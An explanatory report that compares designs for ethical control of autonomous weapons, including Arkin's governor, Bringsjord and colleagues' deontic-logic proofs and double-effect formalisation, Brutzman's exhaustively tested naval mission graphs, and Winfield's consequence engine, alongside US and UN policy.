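The main American policy is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012. The Pentagon updated it in January 2023 without changing its core, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered another update within 90 days, by early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline, so the 2023 requirements may have changed.

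The 2023 directive requires weapons to let operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to Just Security, this doesn't require an operator to control the weapon constantly. The people who authorise and operate it must still follow the laws of war, safety rules and military doctrine. The phrase has no agreed definition, and in 2016 the US mission to the UN described it as deliberately vague, because the right level of judgement depends on the circumstances.

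The directive requires extensive tests, reviews and management oversight before the Pentagon approves a weapon. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) writes that the directive's procedures ensure that weapons work as intended, operate within geographical limits and allow for termination. The 2026 memorandum also calls for testing, and for AI systems that are "controllable", meaning people can monitor them and take corrective action.

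Arkin's design fits this policy fairly well in principle. The operator exercises judgement when she accepts the obligations, the kill zones set geographical limits, and one person can stop a shot. The design is also more specific than "appropriate levels of human judgment", since it sets out who must agree to a release and who receives the log. But an experimenter's walk-through of two missions is far from extensive testing.

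There is still no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons. However, Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that existing humanitarian law applies to them, including the duty to take feasible precautions to protect civilians. The UN negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair told a United Nations meeting. The group's mandate was to set out elements of a possible instrument without deciding whether it would be binding.

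The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on 21 November. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that countries gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. They didn't agree to negotiate a binding treaty, so the conference created no new legal duty concerning human judgement, testing or the ability to stop a weapon.

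Drafts from before the September report indicate what such duties might look like, though the wording may have changed since. The experts' working draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and limits the use of autonomous weapons to what humanitarian law allows. According to *Box V* (2026), a statement to the experts by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, the March 2026 draft stated that responsibility cannot pass to machines. In another statement on that draft, the coalition supported a paragraph on adequately understanding a weapon's effects where it is used. It also pointed out that Additional Protocol I already obliges states to review new weapons.

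The advisor would support the principle that responsibility stays with people, because it links missions and releases to named people. Whether it would provide enough human control depends on how states interpret that term. Turkey told a United Nations meeting that it understood the report's references to control and human judgement to add nothing to existing law and not to require constant direct control at every phase. On that reading, an operator who accepts the constraints before take-off and never sees the target might be exercising enough control. Arkin took a similar view in his chapter for UNODA, writing that "at the highest level, a human is still in the loop" because commanders define the mission.

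## Requiring a proof that an action is permitted

Arkin's governor blocks a shot if its evidence shows that a prohibition applies. In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, instead propose that robots perform only actions that they can prove permissible in a deontic logic that people have chosen. They illustrate the method with hospital robots, but also intend it for robots in warfare.

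### From a written code to a proof

Programmers first translate an ethical code written in ordinary English, such as the laws of war, into formulas and add facts about the robot's surroundings. A program called a theorem prover then uses these formulas to search for a proof that a proposed action is permissible. Bringsjord and colleagues want the prover to use natural deduction, a style of proof close to the way mathematicians reason, so that the people overseeing the robot can follow each proof.

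The simplest logic they describe, standard deontic logic, adds one operator to ordinary propositional logic. Ob(p) means that p ought to be the case. Two other notions follow from it:

Im(p) = Ob(¬p), meaning that p is impermissible

Per(p) = ¬Ob(¬p), meaning that p is permitted

Most inferences use modus ponens, which derives q from p and "if p, then q". The logic also has the axiom Ob(p) → ¬Ob(¬p), under which nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

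Suppose the depot robot proposes to fire at a man. Let c mean that he is a combatant, i that he is inside the fence, m that a clinic is within 100 metres of him, and f that the robot fires at him.

| Line | Formula | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (c ∧ i ∧ ¬m) → Ob(f) | Rules of engagement |
| 2 | m → Ob(¬f) | Laws of war |
| 3 | c | Perception |
| 4 | i | Perception and map |
| 5 | ¬m | A recent survey of the area |
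| 6 | c ∧ i ∧ ¬m | Lines 3, 4 and 5 |
| 7 | Ob(f) | Lines 1 and 6, modus ponens |
| 8 | Ob(f) → ¬Ob(¬f) | Axiom |
| 9 | ¬Ob(¬f) | Lines 7 and 8, modus ponens |

Line 9 is the definition of Per(f), so the robot may fire. A programmer could also end line 1 with Per(f) instead of Ob(f). An order that units "may" engage would then stay a permission. Arkin's model can use such an order only after someone rewrites it as an obligation.

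Standard deontic logic doesn't assign obligations to agents, so "It ought to be that the bridge is destroyed" leaves open who should destroy it. For their hospital example, Bringsjord and colleagues therefore use a logic by the philosopher John Horty that can express what a particular agent ought to do. One robot looks after a patient on life support, and another looks after a patient who needs an expensive painkiller. In the best outcome, the first patient stays on life support and the second gets the drug. The researchers wrote four candidate codes and could prove this outcome only under the one that protects both patients. The proof also assumes that the robots carry out their strictest obligations, which depends on how they are engineered.

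Under the harshest of the four codes, the first robot is obligated to switch off the life support so that the patient's organs can save five other people. A robot running that code would be able to prove that the killing is permitted, because whatever is obligatory is also permitted. The proof shows only that the code permits the killing. Bringsjord and colleagues accept this and leave the choice of code to people. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) objects that there is no widely accepted ethical theory to program in. For weapons, the laws of war partly make up for the lack of one.

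### When a fact is missing

Suppose nobody has surveyed the area recently, so line 5 is missing. The robot's records neither mention a clinic nor rule one out. The prover can't derive line 6, so it finds no proof that firing is permitted. The governor, by contrast, treats the assertion that there is a clinic as false because it isn't in the records, and permits the shot.

| What the records contain | Governor's prohibition check | Proof requirement |
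|---|---|---|
| There is a clinic within 100 metres | Holds fire | Holds fire |
| There is no clinic within 100 metres | Fires | Fires |
| Nothing about clinics | Fires | Holds fire |

When the automated search can't settle a question, Bringsjord and colleagues have the robot suspend its behaviour and consult people.

A programmer could make the governor equally cautious by reversing the condition of each prohibition, but would have to remember to do it each time. A proof requirement makes caution the default for every condition in the rule, but only if whoever wrote the rule included the condition. If line 1 were (c ∧ i) → Ob(f), lines 3 and 4 would be enough to derive Ob(f), and the robot would fire without knowing anything about clinics.

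Every added condition also makes it harder to prove that a lawful shot is permitted. If line 1 had ten conditions, and the robot could establish each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would find a proof for only about 60% of lawful shots (0.95¹⁰).

This is a serious drawback when firing would save lives. Suppose a lorry carrying a bomb is 300 metres from a crowded aid station and driving towards it at 50 km/h, which gives the robot 22 seconds. The robot can't establish that there is no hostage in the cab, so it finds no proof, stops and asks for help. If nobody answers in time, the bomb goes off. Holding fire has moral consequences too, a point that *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) makes against the view that machines shouldn't act when people disagree about what is right. The paper adds that stopping a machine from acting also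 gives up its benefits.

A robot can follow rules without saving fewer people. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) reports simulated rescues in which an agent forbidden to enter hazardous areas completed 81% of its assigned tasks, against 73% for an agent with no such rule. An agent that combined rules with utility rescued more victims than agents using only one of them, and it broke no rules. But crossing a hazard in this test also slowed the agent down, and victims had deadlines, so the rule often helped the rescue. In the case of the lorry, caution and rescue conflict.

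### Contradictions in the code

A proof requirement can also fail by permitting an action it should block. In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so a robot with contradictory formulas could prove any action permissible. If line 1 lacked its exception for clinics and a clinic were nearby, the formulas would yield both Ob(f) and Ob(¬f), which contradicts the axiom. The governor handles the same conflict safely because its prohibitions override its obligations.

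Contradictions can arise even from a sensible code. Bringsjord and colleagues give a version of a paradox from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm:

1. Jones, a surgeon, ought to perform a lifesaving operation.
2. It ought to be that if he operates, he tells the patient he is going to.
3. If he doesn't operate, he ought not to tell the patient that he will.
4. He doesn't operate.

This situation is ordinary, but in standard deontic logic, statements 1 and 2 imply that Jones ought to tell the patient, while 3 and 4 imply that he ought not to. A military robot would probably face many situations like this, since it would work among people who sometimes fail in their duties. Bringsjord and colleagues list the problem among the threats to their method, and in 2006 they were working on logics that could handle broken obligations.

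### Double effect as a set of formal conditions

The same laboratory later moved to a richer logic, the deontic cognitive event calculus. Its obligation operator takes a situation as well as an action, to avoid contradictions such as Chisholm's paradox. The calculus also has operators for what an agent knows, believes, desires and intends. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) uses it to formalise the doctrine, which holds that harm can be acceptable if the agent foresees it but doesn't intend it.

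Knowledge and intention need their own operators because ordinary first-order logic treats different names for the same person as interchangeable. In one example, an agent knows that the owner of a knife is the killer. Moe owns the knife, but the agent doesn't know that Moe is the killer. If "knows" is an ordinary predicate, a prover can replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and derive that the agent knows Moe is the killer, which is a contradiction.

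An action satisfies their version of the doctrine if it meets these conditions:

- F1: The action isn't forbidden.
- F2: Its net utility, up to a chosen time horizon, exceeds a positive threshold γ.
- F3a: The agent intends at least one good effect.
- F3b: The agent doesn't intend any bad effect.
- F4: No bad effect is a means to a good one.

An informal fifth condition requires the agent to prefer not to be in a situation where it has to act. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord left this condition for future work because it involves reasoning about how things could have been different, which is hard to compute.

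Intention matters because two systems can act identically while only one complies with the doctrine. In the paper's example, two self-driving cars must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so when it can, so only the other complies. A verifier therefore needs access to a system's intentions, and can't check a black box if it can observe only the inputs and outputs. Asking the system what it intends would mean trusting its answer.

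For F4, the prover deletes every formula that mentions the people or objects in the bad effect and checks whether the good effect still follows. If a pilot bombs a fuel store and kills the family next door, it still follows that the fuel burns after the formulas about the family are deleted, so their deaths are a side effect. If he bombs the family to frighten their town into surrender, the surrender no longer follows after the deletion, so their deaths are a means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call the definition "far from perfect" but consider it sufficient for a first attempt.

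F2 sets a minimum and doesn't compare alternatives, so the doctrine, like the governor's weapon search, can permit a large bomb even if a small missile would kill fewer civilians.

The intention conditions also treat missing information in opposite ways. With Γ for everything in the robot's formulas, ⊢ for "proves", ⊬ for "doesn't prove" and I for "intends", they are roughly:

F3a: Γ ⊢ I(good effect)

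F3b: Γ ⊬ I(bad effect)

F3a requires a proof, while F3b requires only that no proof exists. An action therefore passes F3b if the formulas leave out a bad intention that the agent has. Under a proof requirement, the action would pass only if there were a proof that the agent does not intend the harm.

The published formula for F1 also appears to have a misplaced symbol. In simplified notation it is Γ ⊬ ¬Ob(¬action). Read literally, this allows an action if the robot can't prove it permissible, so forbidden actions pass and provably permissible ones are stopped. Removing the first ¬ gives Γ ⊬ Ob(¬action), which is a prohibition check. Changing ⊬ to ⊢ gives Γ ⊢ ¬Ob(¬action), which is the 2006 proof requirement. Either repair could express "not forbidden", but a robot missing a relevant fact might act under the prohibition check and hold back under the proof requirement.

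### The tests and how long they took

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested the conditions on two trolley problems from an earlier study of human moral judgement. In both, a runaway trolley is heading for two people. In one, the agent can switch the trolley to a track where it will kill one person. In the other, the agent can push a person in front of the trolley, which stops it but kills the person. Each death has a utility of −1 and γ is 0.5, so saving two people by killing one, counting each death once, gives a net utility of +1 and meets F2.

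The software permitted switching and rejected pushing. If the prover deletes the person on the other track, switching still saves the two people, but if it deletes the person who would be pushed, nothing stops the trolley.

Only F4 gave different results in the two cases, so the test didn't show that the software could detect a bad intention. The programmers gave the agent an obligation to save the two people, and a rule of the calculus turned this obligation into an intention.

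| Step | Switching | Pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas in the scenario | 39 | 38 |
| Simulating what happens without the action | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulating what happens with the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Checking F4 | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |

Checking F1, F3a and F3b took another 0.57 seconds for the two scenarios combined. The switching case therefore took between 2.2 and 2.8 seconds in total, during which the lorry approaching the aid station would travel 30 to 40 metres. This may be fast enough for some decisions, but the description includes only three people and a trolley.

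*AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) applies the method to guns that lock themselves. In one simulation, the AI proves that an attacker's shot is forbidden, finds no proof that double effect overrides the prohibition, and locks his gun. In the other, it lets police shoot an attacker to save four officers. The prover took less than a second to reach the first decision and three seconds to reach the second.

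In this design, the gun stays locked if the AI lacks the knowledge to prove the override. But if the AI lacks the knowledge to prove the prohibition in the first place, perhaps because it hasn't established that the target is innocent, it has no reason to lock the gun.

The police case also shows a weakness in the 2017 test for F4. If the prover deletes the attacker, nobody threatens the officers and they survive, so the test counts his death as a side effect, even though the police save the officers by shooting him. Shots at enemy fighters would often pass F4 for the same reason. The result may be lawful, but the test wrongly treats a means as a side effect.

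The 2017 formalisation appears to have no direct successor from 2025 or 2026. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (2019) cites follow-up work that includes a formal model of self-sacrifice. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) develops a logic for Kant's principle of universal law. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes double effect in a plain-English constitution for an AI agent. One article of the constitution makes intended harm impermissible and foreseen side effects "potentially permissible". Writing the doctrine in English avoids the problem of translating it into formulas, but a theorem prover cannot check the result.

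### Why a richer logic may not answer

A logic is decidable if some procedure can always determine, in a finite number of steps, whether a formula follows from others. Standard deontic logic is decidable, and so is the version of Horty's logic in the hospital example. First-order logic, which can make statements about every person within 100 metres, is undecidable. A systematic search will eventually find a proof if there is one, but it may run forever if there isn't. The deontic cognitive event calculus contains first-order logic, so it is also undecidable.

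In practice, a robot must stop searching after some fixed time. Under the 2006 rule, stopping does not lead to unlawful shots, because the robot does not fire without a proof. Stopping is less safe under F3b, because the action passes if the designer treats a search that runs out of time as a failure to find a bad intention. This becomes more likely as the situation gets more complicated.

Bringsjord and colleagues had a better standard in 2006 for showing that a conclusion doesn't follow. They looked for a counter-model, a possible situation in which all the premises are true and the conclusion is false. But Govindarajulu and Bringsjord explicitly reject reasoning from models in their calculus, so a designer can't simply add this check to F3b.

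Arkin chose a less expressive logic. In an interview with Weng on Robohub, he credited Bringsjord with earlier work on deontic logic and said his own logic "doesn't have to be deep because it is so explicit in many cases". Such a logic is reasonable for a rule about kill zones but has more trouble with a rule that depends on what someone intends.

In 2006, Bringsjord and colleagues responded to the worry about speed by estimating that a robot's code, facts and general knowledge would come to no more than four million formulas, which they argued provers could already handle quickly enough. But the later trolley cases, which used a more expressive logic, took seconds with fewer than 40 formulas. In 2017, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord were "cautiously optimistic", because people who verify software routinely face undecidable problems and still get results. They suggested building a library of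 common proof patterns. They also conceded that their formalisation, like the governor's constraints, cannot handle uncertainty.

One objection to this approach is that some situations have no clear rules. Bringsjord and colleagues responded in 2006 by advising against deploying robots in life-or-death situations unless experts can state the governing principles in clear English.

### Ethical reasoning in the operating system

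Even a perfect prover is useless if someone can remove it. In *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015) imagine terrorists stealing a NATO robot and deleting its ethical controls, which run as ordinary software above the operating system. The researchers compare this with the speed limiters in many cars, which owners can disable without making the car harder to drive.

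They propose that every robot's operating system include an "ethical substrate" between all the higher-level software and the robot's sensors and actuators. Every planned action and every new or updated module would have to pass through it. A module could be a neural network or anything else, as long as it comes with a logical description of what it knows and what it treats as obligatory, optional or forbidden.

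The substrate would check these descriptions together, because modules that are harmless separately can conflict. In a small demonstration, one module obliges a care robot to look after a patient's needs, and another records that the patient needs money and that the robot has no legal way to earn any. The robot's knowledge includes that it can only give money it has, and that the only other way to get money is to sell drugs, which is illegal. Its designers have forbidden illegal acts. Each module passes when checked alone, but a theorem prover finds the contradiction when it checks everything together. The substrate could then reject the new module or look for the smallest change that removes the conflict. This also reduces the risk that a contradiction makes every action provable.

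The system the laboratory was building in 2015 fell short of this. With partners at other universities and funding from the US Navy, the laboratory was adding ethical reasoning to an existing robot platform in layers. *RPI's teaching robots right from wrong* names the Navy's programme officer as Paul Bello, who co-wrote the 2006 proposal. A fast, shallow layer examines each situation first. If it detects an ethical problem, it passes the case to a second layer, which compares it with past decisions. If the comparison gives no confident answer, slower layers with richer logics take over.

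The layers save time, but they also weaken the proof requirement. The robot looks for a proof only if the fast layer flags the action as needing one. If that layer fails to flag the tent clinic, the slower layers are never applied to the case and the action goes ahead. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that the design doesn't meet their own requirement that all plans and actions pass through the ethical system.

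They faced two practical obstacles. Their laboratory had no access to the operating systems of military or healthcare robots, and very few people were trained to verify such software formally. Verification would be even harder for a substrate with an unusually expressive logic. In 2021, Bringsjord and colleagues answered the objection that hackers could remove the AI from a gun by proposing to put the ethical controls in hardware that nobody can alter. This would also make mistakes in the controls harder to correct.

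## Naval missions that can be tested exhaustively

Don Brutzman and colleagues at the US Naval Postgraduate School once had a robot submarine reason from general rules, much as a theorem prover does, but later stopped using this method for mission control. They now put ethical constraints in the robot's mission orders and keep the orders simple enough for a person to test every course the mission could take.

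In *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles*, Brutzman, Davis and colleagues (2013) contrast this with building a robot that makes its own moral decisions, which they think would need models of moral reasoning that nobody has developed. They cite Arkin as the example, although his governor only matches facts against a list of conditions. The bigger difference is that Arkin's governor has standing constraints that apply to every mission, while Brutzman's team writes constraints into each mission's orders, beside the tasks they limit. Lucas (2013), a philosopher and co-author of the paper, asks elsewhere why anyone should debate artificial moral cognition when it would be enough for machines to work reliably, safely and within the law.

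### Three layers modelled on a ship's command

The team's control software follows the Rational Behavior Model, which dates from 1993 and copies the chain of command on a crewed submarine:

| Level | Counterpart on a submarine | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Commanding officer | Chooses the next goal, such as "search area A" |
| Tactical | Officer of the deck and other watch officers | Plans the search, avoids obstacles and maintains a model of the surroundings |
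| Execution | Junior crew | Moves the rudder and diving planes and sets the engine speed |

The Execution level is reactive, the Strategic level is deliberative, and the Tactical level is some of both, since it plans routes and responds to obstacles. People do most of the deliberating for the Strategic level before launch. The software at that level doesn't track time or position. It starts a goal, waits for the Tactical level to report how the goal ended, and looks up what comes next.

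The team's first vehicle, Phoenix, was about six feet long and went to sea in the mid-1990s. Its Strategic level used Prolog, a logic programming language, to search for a way to satisfy the mission's goals under a set of rules and facts. Phoenix worked well, but Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020) recount in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* that the researchers realised they couldn't, in general, prove such a mission correct. For its successor, Aries, they used a fixed graph of goals and checked every possible outcome to confirm that the missions did what they intended. Neither vehicle had ethical constraints in its mission software, so these sea trials support the control method but didn't test ethical control.

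### Counting the paths through a mission

A mission in this design is a finite set of goals. Each goal ends in one of three ways: it succeeds, it fails, or the vehicle stops because it is about to break a constraint. For each ending, the orders name the next goal or end the mission. The whole plan is therefore a function

next(goal, outcome)

whose value is another goal, "mission complete" or "mission aborted".

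As an example, suppose an unmanned boat has to protect a merchant ship from pirates. This mission is simpler than the team's own version:

| Goal | If it succeeds | If it fails | If it would break a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the merchant ship | Goal 2 | Goal 4 | Goal 4 |
| 2. Warn the pirates away | Goal 4 | Goal 3 | Goal 4 |
| 3. Fire on the pirate boats | Goal 4 | Goal 4 | Goal 4 |
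| 4. Return | Complete | Aborted | Aborted |

The easiest way to count the paths is to start from the end. Goal 4 has three outcomes, so there are 3 paths from it. All three outcomes of goal 3 lead to goal 4, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 paths from goal 3. For the other two goals:

paths from goal 2 = 3 + 9 + 3 = 15

paths from goal 1 = 15 + 3 + 3 = 21

A person tests a mission by taking the place of the Tactical level. The program announces a goal, the tester types how it ended, and the program announces the next one. Testing all 21 paths would take 21 minutes at a minute each. The tester could confirm that the boat never starts to fire unless it has found the merchant ship and the pirates have ignored a warning, because this is true of all nine paths that reach goal 3.

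She could also just read the table. The next goal depends only on the current goal and its outcome, so the 12 entries describe everything the Strategic level can do. But if somebody had typed "Goal 3" where a failed search should lead to "Goal 4", she would probably notice the mistake sooner in a test, when the boat failed to find the ship and then opened fire.

The team's Prolog program for running missions is 14 lines long, and the orders for its standard example take another 28. In that example, a submarine searches area A, takes a sample there, searches area B, meets a second vehicle and goes to a recovery point. If each of these five goals can only succeed or fail, the mission has 18 possible paths.

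A mission with n goals and no loops has at most 3ⁿ paths. With eight goals, that is up to 6,561 paths, which would take a tester about 109 hours at one minute each. A computer could run them far faster, as model checkers do for much larger systems, but a commander wouldn't read all the results.

Loops make exhaustive testing even harder. In 2013, Brutzman and colleagues said it was possible if the graph had no loops and was reasonably simple. But real missions often repeat a step. If the boat may give up to three warnings before it fires, the 21 paths become 33. *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) allows loops if a time-out guarantees that the mission ends. Even with a time-out, a boat that could keep going back to searching, following and warning for six hours might have too many paths for anyone to try by hand.

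### Constraints and the third outcome

A constraint can apply to the whole mission or to particular goals, and the vehicle has to keep checking it while the goal is under way. In the submarine example, one constraint requires the vehicle to detect surface ships within 5,000 metres, and another requires it to stay at least 1,000 metres away from them. Detecting ships early gives the submarine time to keep its distance. If a ship approaches at 20 knots while the submarine is stationary, detection at 5,000 metres leaves six and a half minutes before the ship reaches the 1,000-metre limit, compared with about 19 seconds for detection at 1,200 metres.

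The 2013 paper also describes an enemy submarine that escapes into a protected marine reserve, where pursuit is illegal. The robot chasing it either aborts the mission or asks its commander for a decision.

At first the team treated the breach of a constraint as an ordinary failure, but the two may call for different responses. If the submarine searches area A and finds nothing, it makes sense to try area B. If it can't search area A without breaking a constraint, the commander may prefer it to go straight to the rendezvous. The 2013 paper therefore suggested a third outcome. *Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Robots Under Human Supervision* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2018) adopted it.

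In a test log in the 2013 paper, the program's behavior doesn't appear to match the constraints printed with the log. Under those constraints, the submarine should go to the rendezvous if it can't search area A ethically. But when the tester answers that an ethical search of area A isn't possible, the program moves on to area B. The paper doesn't comment on the difference. Testing every path catches this kind of mistake only if somebody compares each result with what the orders were meant to do.

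### What the ontology checks

Before anyone tests the paths, an automated reasoner can check the orders against the Mission Execution Ontology. An ontology in this sense is a formal vocabulary, here for missions, goals, constraints and vehicles, with rules for how they may relate to each other. The team wrote it in OWL, the Web Ontology Language, after rejecting Prolog for this job because some checks might never reach an answer. The rules in the first version include these:

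- A mission starts with exactly one goal.
- Each outcome of a goal leads to at most one next goal.
- No goal can follow itself, even by way of other goals.
- A constraint on the mission applies to every goal in it.
- A vehicle can perform a mission only if it can carry out every goal and recognise when it is about to break each constraint.

The last rule matters most for ethical control. If the orders require the boat to stay away from lifeboats, but nobody has recorded that any of its sensors can recognise one, the mission isn't valid for that boat. Arkin's governor has no such check, so its constraints can refer to things that the robot can't detect.

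But the reasoner relies on a person's statement that the boat can recognise lifeboats. It has no data on how often the camera mistakes a lifeboat for a fishing boat, or on how the camera performs in fog. Brutzman and colleagues explain that the ontology leaves out the conditions that count as an imminent breach, which developers have to describe separately.

The first version of the rules also allows a mission to have no constraints. If an officer forgot to require human authorisation for goal 3, the pirate mission could still pass as valid. Under Arkin's scheme, the standing prohibitions would apply even if the mission orders didn't mention them. The team plans to use written queries to search missions for such gaps. A query that listed every attack goal lacking an authorisation constraint would be simple to write, but somebody would still have to decide which constraints are compulsory.

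OWL causes two further problems, which the 2022 paper acknowledges. OWL doesn't treat a missing fact as false, so if the orders name no first goal, the reasoner may infer that an unmentioned one exists. It also allows one thing to have two names, so if the orders name two first goals by mistake, the reasoner may infer that they are the same goal instead of reporting an error. For safety checks, a designer wants an error in both cases, and the team was looking at another standard, SHACL, that would avoid these inferences.

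### The four example missions

The 2020 report, which the arms company Raytheon funded, applies the method to four missions of increasing difficulty:

| Mission | The robot's task | What makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Sailor overboard | Find and track the sailor until rescue | The robot must not get in the way of the ship's own rescue |
| Lifeboat tracking | Find a distant lifeboat and stay with it | Communications may fail, and fuel may run low |
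| Pirate boats attack | Find a merchant ship, warn the pirates and fire if necessary | Lethal force over a long period, with a commander's authorisation |
| Hospital ship decoy | Defend a naval force | An enemy makes a hospital ship give off a warship's electronic signals |

The researchers propose using these missions as qualification levels, so a robot would have to pass the easier ones before a navy trusted it with the harder ones.

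The sailor mission has the fullest results. People ran its eight phases interactively in Prolog and Lisp, and the team also ran it in AUV Workbench, the team's simulator for unmanned vehicles. The report is less clear about the other three missions. It includes decision diagrams for all of them and a picture of all four missions laid out in the simulator, but states that demonstrations "are now needed for all missions". It lists automatic testing of every choice in every mission as future work. The team had tested the Aries missions exhaustively, but the report doesn't show that the team had done the same for the two missions that involve lethal force.

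The checks found gaps in the vocabulary for writing orders. The goal "SampleEnvironment" was an awkward way to tell a robot to look for ships, and "MonitorTransmissions" didn't distinguish sending from receiving. The lifeboat and pirate missions also showed that loops need explicit stopping conditions. These findings are useful to people who write orders, but they give little evidence of how often a robot would obey the law.

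The hospital ship mission compares two designs. In one, a swarm of robots detects the signals and attacks at once, which the researchers call a war crime. In the other, the robots first try to identify the ship and need a person's authorisation to use lethal force. The person doesn't give it, so the robots don't attack. The second design is sensible, but the researchers built the result into the comparison, because only one version includes the check. A harder test would have an enemy who also deceives the commander. Another useful test would have a real warship attack when the commander can't reply in time.

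Elsewhere, the report allows people to give authorisation "in advance" and store it in the robot's memory. That would help if communications failed, but the robot could then fire on the hospital ship if it misidentified it.

The project doesn't seem to have published newer results. Its web page, the Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*, still described the same four missions in June 2026, as did the front page of its code repository, *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems and Robots*, in July 2025. An undated flyer from the school puts the test missions at the start of level 5 on the nine-level technology readiness scale. Level 5 means roughly that engineers have shown parts of a system working in a realistic setting.

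### The sensors that choose the branch

Testing all 21 paths of the pirate mission shows what the boat will do after each report from the Tactical level, but not whether the reports are right. Suppose the boat warns a fishing crew whose radio is broken. The crew keeps coming, the Tactical level reports that the warning has failed, and the Strategic level moves on to goal 3. Every step follows a path that the tester approved, yet the boat will fire on the fishermen unless a constraint or a person stops the attack.

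If the boat reported each outcome correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all four reports right on only about 81% (0.95⁴) of the missions that should take the longest path. On the rest, it would leave the correct path, even though every path had passed its test.

The design handles detected failures well. The Tactical level may contain search routines with too many possible states to test exhaustively. If one of these routines gets stuck, a time-out reports a failure, and the orders already specify what to do next. A false report of success is worse because the Strategic level cannot distinguish it from a true one.

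Brutzman and colleagues state that their work assumes a robot can interpret its situation well enough to recognise an imminent breach. They also assume that whoever writes the mission has already settled any conflict between ethical priorities.

In 2013, the team had reason to think that perception would be less of a problem for its vehicles, because few civilians are under water and charts mark most structures on the seabed. This argument is good for a submarine surveying an empty stretch of sea, but weaker for the later missions, which put robots among merchant crews, pirates and hospital ships.

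### Holding the person who gives the order to account

The researchers defend simple missions mainly because a person can understand them completely. A naval commander is already accountable for units that are out of sight, provided those units are qualified and have clear orders. The 2020 report sets three conditions for treating robots the same way: the operator understands how the mission flows, both the operator and the vehicle can read the orders, and the orders contain only behaviours and constraints that people already trust. According to the 2013 account, after exhaustive testing, a senior mission specialist can approve the orders and reasonably accept legal accountability for any errors.

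This is a stronger basis for accountability than the signature in Arkin's design, because the operator approves the actual orders instead of a separate description of them. Brutzman's team writes the orders in a structured language that officers can read and that software can translate into code for different robots. The translation could introduce mistakes, so the team would need to test the translated version too. The team also proposes digital signatures and a shared record of all orders, so that investigators could tell whether a robot had followed its commander's orders or an enemy's.

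An operator who has gone through every path in a mission can't claim she didn't know that an ignored warning could lead to an attack. If she approved a mission that let the robot boat fire after a single unanswered radio call, and it killed fishermen, it would be fair to blame her for their deaths. It would be harder to blame her if the mission required three warnings, by radio, siren and light, and the robot boat wrongly reported that it had given all three.

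The 2022 paper requires that any failure be traceable to a specific person, who may be a programmer, a manufacturer or an operator. The ontology is a natural place to do this, because each statement that a vehicle can carry out a goal or recognise a constraint is a claim somebody has made about its equipment. If a navy recorded who made each claim and what tests supported it, investigators could find out, for example, who had vouched for the boat's ability to tell whether its siren had sounded.

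## Simulating consequences and checking sequences of actions

In 2007, Arkin noted that a robot can carry out a series of actions that are each permissible but together amount to something the law forbids. He left this gap in his model for future work. The governor and the proof requirement both apply to one proposed action at a time. The naval mission graphs control the order of a robot's goals, but a person can test every path only if the plan is short.

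Suppose the depot robot uses its loudspeaker to tell a fighter outside the fence that nobody will hurt him if he comes in through the gate with his rifle on his back. The broadcast is permissible because it is non-lethal. When he walks in ten minutes later, the robot registers a combatant inside the fence with certainty 0.95. It has an obligation to engage him and no prohibition applies, so it shoots him. If a soldier planned this, it would be perfidy, the crime of killing an enemy after inviting him to rely on the protection of the law.

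The filter g can't prevent the shot, because its only inputs are the proposed response ρ and the situation S_j, which lists only what the robot detects now. If a second fighter walked through the same gate in the same way but had never heard a promise, the inputs to g would be identical. It would therefore give the same answer for both men, although only one of the shots would be lawful. To distinguish the two cases, the filter needs a record of what happened earlier, so rewording the constraints doesn't help.

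Harm can also build up gradually. If the constraints allow each attack to destroy one house, twelve attacks can destroy a street of twelve houses. Arkin's guilt variable keeps a total across attacks, but its self-assessment leaves out damage to buildings when that damage matched the forecast.

### Choosing the action with the least predicted harm

In 2014 Alan Winfield and colleagues built a robot that simulates the results of its possible actions before choosing one. They call the component that does this a consequence engine. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) explains it with the example of a human walking towards a hole.

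The engine simulates every available action and predicts the result for the human and the robot. A safe outcome scores 0, a collision 4 and a fall into the hole 10. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot defaults to a safe action. Otherwise it takes the action least dangerous for the human. A robot that normally avoids people can therefore block someone's path, because a collision is rated less dangerous than a fall.

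Arkin's governor can remove a harmful action, but it always permits doing nothing. The consequence engine instead scores doing nothing like any other action. Dennis and Fisher point out that the engine also simulates how people will move, so it can detect the harm that would follow if the robot failed to intercept someone.

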